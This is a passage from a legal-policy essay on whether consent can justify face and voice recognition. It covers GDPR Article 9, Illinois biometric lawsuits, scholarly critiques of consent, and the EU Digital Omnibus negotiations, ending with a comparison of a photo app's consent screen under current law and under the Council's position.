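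The customer's household exemption does not cover the vendor, because under Recital 18 the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. A vendor that trains on the recordings, or keeps templates for its own purposes, is a controller and needs its own exception under Article 9. Vendors usually decide how matching works and how long templates are kept, so it is hard for them to argue that they merely carry out the owner's instructions. If a regulator accepted that argument for an indoor camera, nobody would have to ask the guests for consent, since the owner would be exempt and the vendor would owe the guests little more than security.

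In Illinois, the biometric act protects even people who have no account with the company. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photographs of him. A trial judge thought it unreasonable to expect Facebook to get consent from strangers, but the federal appeals court rejected that reasoning in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024). Zellmer still lost, because the numbers Facebook computed for faces it didn't recognise could not identify anyone. In December 2025 another Illinois resident, Katelin Cruz, sued Fireflies.AI, alleging that its meeting assistant had made a voiceprint of her in a meeting she joined, although she had never opened an account.

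The same month, Amazon launched Familiar Faces, which lets Ring doorbells recognise regular visitors. Amazon did not offer it in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, which all restrict the use of biometric data. Elsewhere in the United States the feature is off by default, so the doorbell's owner must opt in, but visitors have no setting of their own.

People in public accept that others will see them, but this is a weak objection to the bystander argument, because a woman who accepts that her neighbour may notice her has not agreed to a device logging her third visit this month. A better objection is that the doorbell can delete a courier's face data as soon as it finds no match, so the courier loses almost nothing. The courier still has not consented, but the small harm is a good reason for lawmakers to write a narrow exemption for unmatched faces, with a duty to delete the data at once.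 Consent is easier to get in meetings, because the host can ask each guest before the software enrols a voice.

### Whether anyone can agree to face surveillance

The philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog make a broader claim in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* (2019). They build on the work of Nancy Kim, a contract law scholar who asks which acts people can consent to. For Kim, consent requires an intentional act, knowledge and voluntariness.

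Selinger and Hartzog argue that people don't know enough about face surveillance to give valid consent to it. The risk to someone who enrols depends on which databases a company or government later connects, who buys the company, and what the software can do in ten years. Neither the person nor the company knows these things at enrolment.

They also argue that consent would fall short even if people understood what they were agreeing to. Most people in a crowd are in plain view but hard to identify, a protection the two authors call obscurity, and face recognition removes it. Because each person who enrols makes the system more useful and scanning more ordinary, even for those who refused, one person's permission can't justify the loss to others.

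An obvious objection to the argument from ignorance is that it would also rule out consent to surgery, since patients don't know how it will turn out. Selinger and Hartzog could reply that a surgeon can list the likely outcomes, owes the patient professional duties, and puts mainly the patient at risk. There is no comparable list of outcomes for a face template in a police or advertising database. But there is a fairly short one for a template that never leaves a phone, so the argument is weak for ordinary face unlock.

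Selinger and Hartzog doubt that consent can justify any use of face recognition, including verification. The best argument for applying their view to face unlock is that people who use it may come to accept face scans elsewhere. The evidence for this is thin and mixed. Facebook deleted its face templates in 2021, which shows that adoption can be reversed, but the lawsuit over Meta's glasses alleges that the company has since built another recognition system.

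Another objection is that many private choices harm third parties, and the law usually regulates the harm without declaring everyone's consent invalid. Selinger and Hartzog can accept this, because they favour a ban on face surveillance, which would apply whatever individuals agree to. Some such bans already exist. Portland forbids private businesses to use face recognition in places open to the public. The EU's AI Act forbids building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or CCTV, even with users' consent.

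### Consent as a fiction

In *Murky Consent* (2024), the privacy scholar Daniel Solove extends the doubt to nearly all consent to data processing. American law often infers consent from continued use of a service, which he doesn't consider evidence of agreement. European law asks for express consent, but people get more requests than they can consider, and even experts can't predict what an algorithm will do with the data. Someone with 100 accounts would need almost 17 hours a year to spend ten minutes on each company's requests. Graßl and colleagues' cookie experiments are consistent with this, since participants often admitted to not reading the request.

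Solove would keep consent as a weak licence that regulators can easily overturn, and add four duties for companies that rely on it: to obtain consent appropriately, to respect people's reasonable expectations, to be loyal to them, and to avoid unreasonable risk. Suppose the photo app's users agree to terms that allow face grouping and "sharing with partners". Under Solove's approach, the company still couldn't sell their face templates to a data broker, because hardly anyone who wants sorted albums expects that.

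The argument that people get too many consent requests is weaker for faces than for cookies, since companies rarely ask for a face template. The argument that people don't understand what they are agreeing to is just as strong, because they can't tell from even a clear, rare request what a future model could do with the data. A more serious difficulty is that the four duties in Solove's proposal are vague. A company planning a feature can check whether a consent box is pre-ticked, but it would have to guess what a court will later call disloyal. The GDPR already does part of what Solove proposes, since its principles of fairness and data minimisation apply even when consent is valid. His proposal would therefore change more in the United States than in Europe.

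### What consent still protects

The best defence of consent is that people want different things, so a single rule for everyone would be wrong for some of them. Someone whose hands shake may be glad to stop typing a PIN. A blind person may want glasses that name friends as they walk in, while someone hiding from a violent partner may want no biometric template stored anywhere.

The evidence against consent is mostly about why people agree. They do so out of habit, because the button is blue, or because they can't find how to refuse. A refusal protects people even when they haven't read anything, so they would lose that protection if products stopped asking.

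Where consent cannot do the job, someone else has to decide, and it is hard to say who should be trusted to do so. The company profits from the data. Regulators disagree with each other, as the ICO and the AEPD have over age estimation and Yoti's app. Governments are large users of face recognition, and the French interior ministry overrode its own regulator's advice on Alicem. In his 2013 article *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, Solove acknowledged the problem and warned that paternalistic rules deny people choices even more directly than poor consent does.

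The argument that consent respects people's autonomy does not justify aiming a doorbell camera or a pair of smart glasses at strangers. Respect for the owner's autonomy can't justify ignoring a courier's, and the courier has no chance to refuse. The argument is strongest where the person asked for consent is the person whose data the company uses and where refusing has few drawbacks, as with an optional face unlock.

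### Legitimate interest and its limits

The GDPR's main alternative to consent for private companies is legitimate interest. The company decides first and the person may object afterwards. Suppose the photo app wants to train an image generator on uploads. It has to pass three tests:

- The interest must be lawful, real and clearly stated. "A generator that makes better avatars" would probably do, but "innovation" would not.
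- The processing must be necessary. The company has to consider whether licensed or synthetic pictures would serve as well.
- The interest must not be outweighed by those of the people affected. What users reasonably expect matters here, as does the presence of children and the chance that the model will reproduce someone's face.

The company also has to tell people about the processing and handle their objections. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a person can object on grounds "relating to his or her particular situation". The company may refuse if it shows compelling reasons, unless the objection is to direct marketing, which it must always accept.

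At least one court has accepted this route for ordinary personal data. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne rejected a consumer group's urgent request to stop Meta training its AI on adults' public posts, partly because Meta had told users about the training and let them opt out.

Article 9 does not let companies rely on legitimate interest to process data that identify people by face or voice, as World learned in Bavaria. This makes sense because legitimate interest lets a company weigh its own profit against other people's rights, at least until a regulator checks, and EU lawmakers did not leave that judgment to companies for the most sensitive data.

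The Article 9 ban can also affect an image generator that identifies nobody, because some uploads will show a hospital bed or a place of worship. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* the CJEU held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set if a single item is sensitive. Lawyers dispute when an ordinary photograph reveals health or religion, but on a strict reading almost any large collection of pictures falls under Article 9.

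### The Commission's proposal of November 2025

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several digital laws. Three of its changes to the GDPR would reduce the role of consent in processing face and voice data.

The verification exemption, a new Article 9(2)(l), would let a company process biometric data where this is necessary to confirm someone's identity and the data, or the means of verification, are under that person's sole control. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus a victory for technology or commerciality* summarises it as a new condition for processing special category data, which means that explicit consent would no longer be needed to lift the ban on processing such data.

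The *leftover-data exemption*, a new Article 9(2)(k), concerns sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* lists biometric data as one type of such data. Companies would first have to try to avoid collecting it. They would then have to remove any they found or, if removal took disproportionate effort, protect it from appearing in outputs or reaching others.

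The third change, Article 88c, would confirm that companies can develop and operate AI based on legitimate interest. The law firm Loyens & Loeff stresses in *The Digital Omnibus* that companies would still have to be transparent, assess necessity, minimise data and let people object. The Commission also suggested that the balance may favour training that improves security, accessibility or fairness. The Commission's text included an unconditional right to object, which is stronger than the one in Article 21.

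The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, gave a mixed verdict on 11 February 2026. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* reports that they welcomed the verification exemption. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they also wanted the preamble to favour less intrusive checks where reasonable. Both bodies supported the aim of the leftover-data exemption but asked for a clearer scope and for safeguards throughout a system's life. They considered Article 88c unnecessary because companies can already rely on legitimate interest for AI in some cases.

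### How the governments changed it

The EU's national governments negotiate in the Council of the EU, where the text changed direction more than once. According to *Assessment of the first draft*, by European Digital Rights (EDRi), their first draft kept the verification exemption but limited it to one-to-one verification, required the data to be in the person's possession as well as their control, and added that EU or national law must authorise the processing. A revised text from the Cypriot presidency allowed biometric verification only where necessary and proportionate, and excluded data collected through prompts from the leftover-data exemption (Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*).

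Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that Article 88c was rejected in a draft of 15 April, but similar language was back on 21 May (Tar and Newman, 2026, *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says*). Anyone who proposes replacing individual choice with a trusted decision-maker has to account for such reversals.

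Some governments thought the safeguards went too far. One complained in June that the "added requirements" for biometric verification defeated the purpose of simplification (Council of the EU, *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text*, 2026). The presidency's draft of 22 June changed 14 articles of the GDPR and added another clarification on biometric data to the preamble (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026). The Council then took the item off its agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time (AAVIT, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

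The governments finally agreed on 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The agreed text, document ST 14756/2026, keeps both exemptions in some form.

Under the leftover-data exemption described in *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), sensitive data may be present only incidentally and as a residue, so a company can't collect them on purpose. The company must delete any it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, it must keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. Cornelißen lists no special limit for prompts.

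For the biometric verification exemption, White reports that the mandate adds new safeguards for using sensitive data, but doesn't list them. The earlier drafts suggest what they are likely to be. For an ordinary app, the most important condition is whether a specific law must authorise the processing. If so, an app without such a law couldn't use the exemption.

Article 88c was kept as Article 88bis. It still requires a balance against people's interests, and Cornelißen adds that safeguards and the Article 21 right to object would apply to all AI processing of personal data, whatever its legal basis.

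The rest of the package affects biometric products less directly. The Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow, but would let pseudonymised data count as non-personal for a recipient who can't identify the people it describes. A buyer of unnamed portraits, though, may need only a face search engine to identify the people in them. Websites would have to let users refuse cookies with one click, and couldn't ask again for the same purpose for four months. Companies would have to report data breaches to regulators only when the risk is high, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so.

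### Critics and supporters

The campaign group noyb calls the Council's position a "digital expropriation". noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that Article 88bis would make AI processing lawful almost automatically, even for data people entered decades ago and for people who were never customers. It also argues that the promised safeguards add nothing because Articles 21 and 24 already apply. Those articles do already apply, but "automatically" overstates the text Cornelißen describes, under which a company can still lose the balancing test. The fear is more reasonable as a prediction, because a regulator may hesitate to rule against a use of data that the law names as an example of a legitimate interest.

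EDRi wants lawmakers to drop the package (EDRi, *The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). It objects that the verification exemption would create a special legal route that makes biometric login normal where a less intrusive check would do. Macrofit's old turnstiles show the risk, because a fingerprint template on the member's own card comes close to sole control. If explicit consent were no longer necessary, Article 7(4) would no longer protect members who refused, because it applies only to consent. The gym would still need a legal basis under Article 6 and would have to explain why a QR code wouldn't do.

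Supporters of the reform argue that Europe can't build competitive AI while it is legally unclear whether companies may train on data. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reports that Aura Salla, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, called for a "real deregulation agenda". Several supporters think the governments diluted the reform. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that the Council is moving power to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026) urges the Council not to put speed before competitiveness.

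Salla's counterpart, the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand, rejects any compromise on data protection. The two were working through more than 1,500 amendments in October. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which it can negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. According to Ströbele Romero, Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected in the Council that an article about AI breaks with the GDPR's neutrality between technologies, while Spain wanted companies to justify any use of real data.

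### The photo app's consent screen

The table compares the present law with the Council's position, assuming that it passed unchanged.

| Question on the screen | Now | Under the Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock with my face, template on my phone? | Explicit consent | Possibly no explicit consent, depending on the safeguards |
| Unlock with my face, template on the company's server? | Explicit consent | Explicit consent, unless the user alone controls the data |
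| Group my pictures by face? | Explicit consent | Explicit consent |
| Train the image generator on my pictures? | Consent, or legitimate interest with a risk under Article 9 | Legitimate interest, with notice and a right to object |
| Train the face recogniser on my pictures? | Explicit consent, on the safer reading | Probably explicit consent |

Face unlock would change little for the user. The express statement about a template could disappear, but the user would still have to switch the feature on and hold up their face. A company that stored templates on its own servers, as Yoti does, would gain nothing unless it gave up control of them. Face grouping would not change, because it compares one face with many.

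The company could replace the question about the image generator with a notice and an objection form. Users who can now stay out of the training set by leaving a box empty would have to find the form and give a reason, and those who did nothing would be included. This would switch the default from off to on, and the experiments on defaults suggest that it would substantially affect how many users are included.

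A face recognition model is different, because the company wants the faces themselves and can't call them incidental. A company that trained one model to both draw and recognise people would be tempted to describe it as a drawing tool, so regulators would have to look at what the model can do.

The wedding guest in a user's album never saw the old screen and wouldn't see the new notice. She could object to the training under Article 21, but first she would have to find out that the app had her picture.
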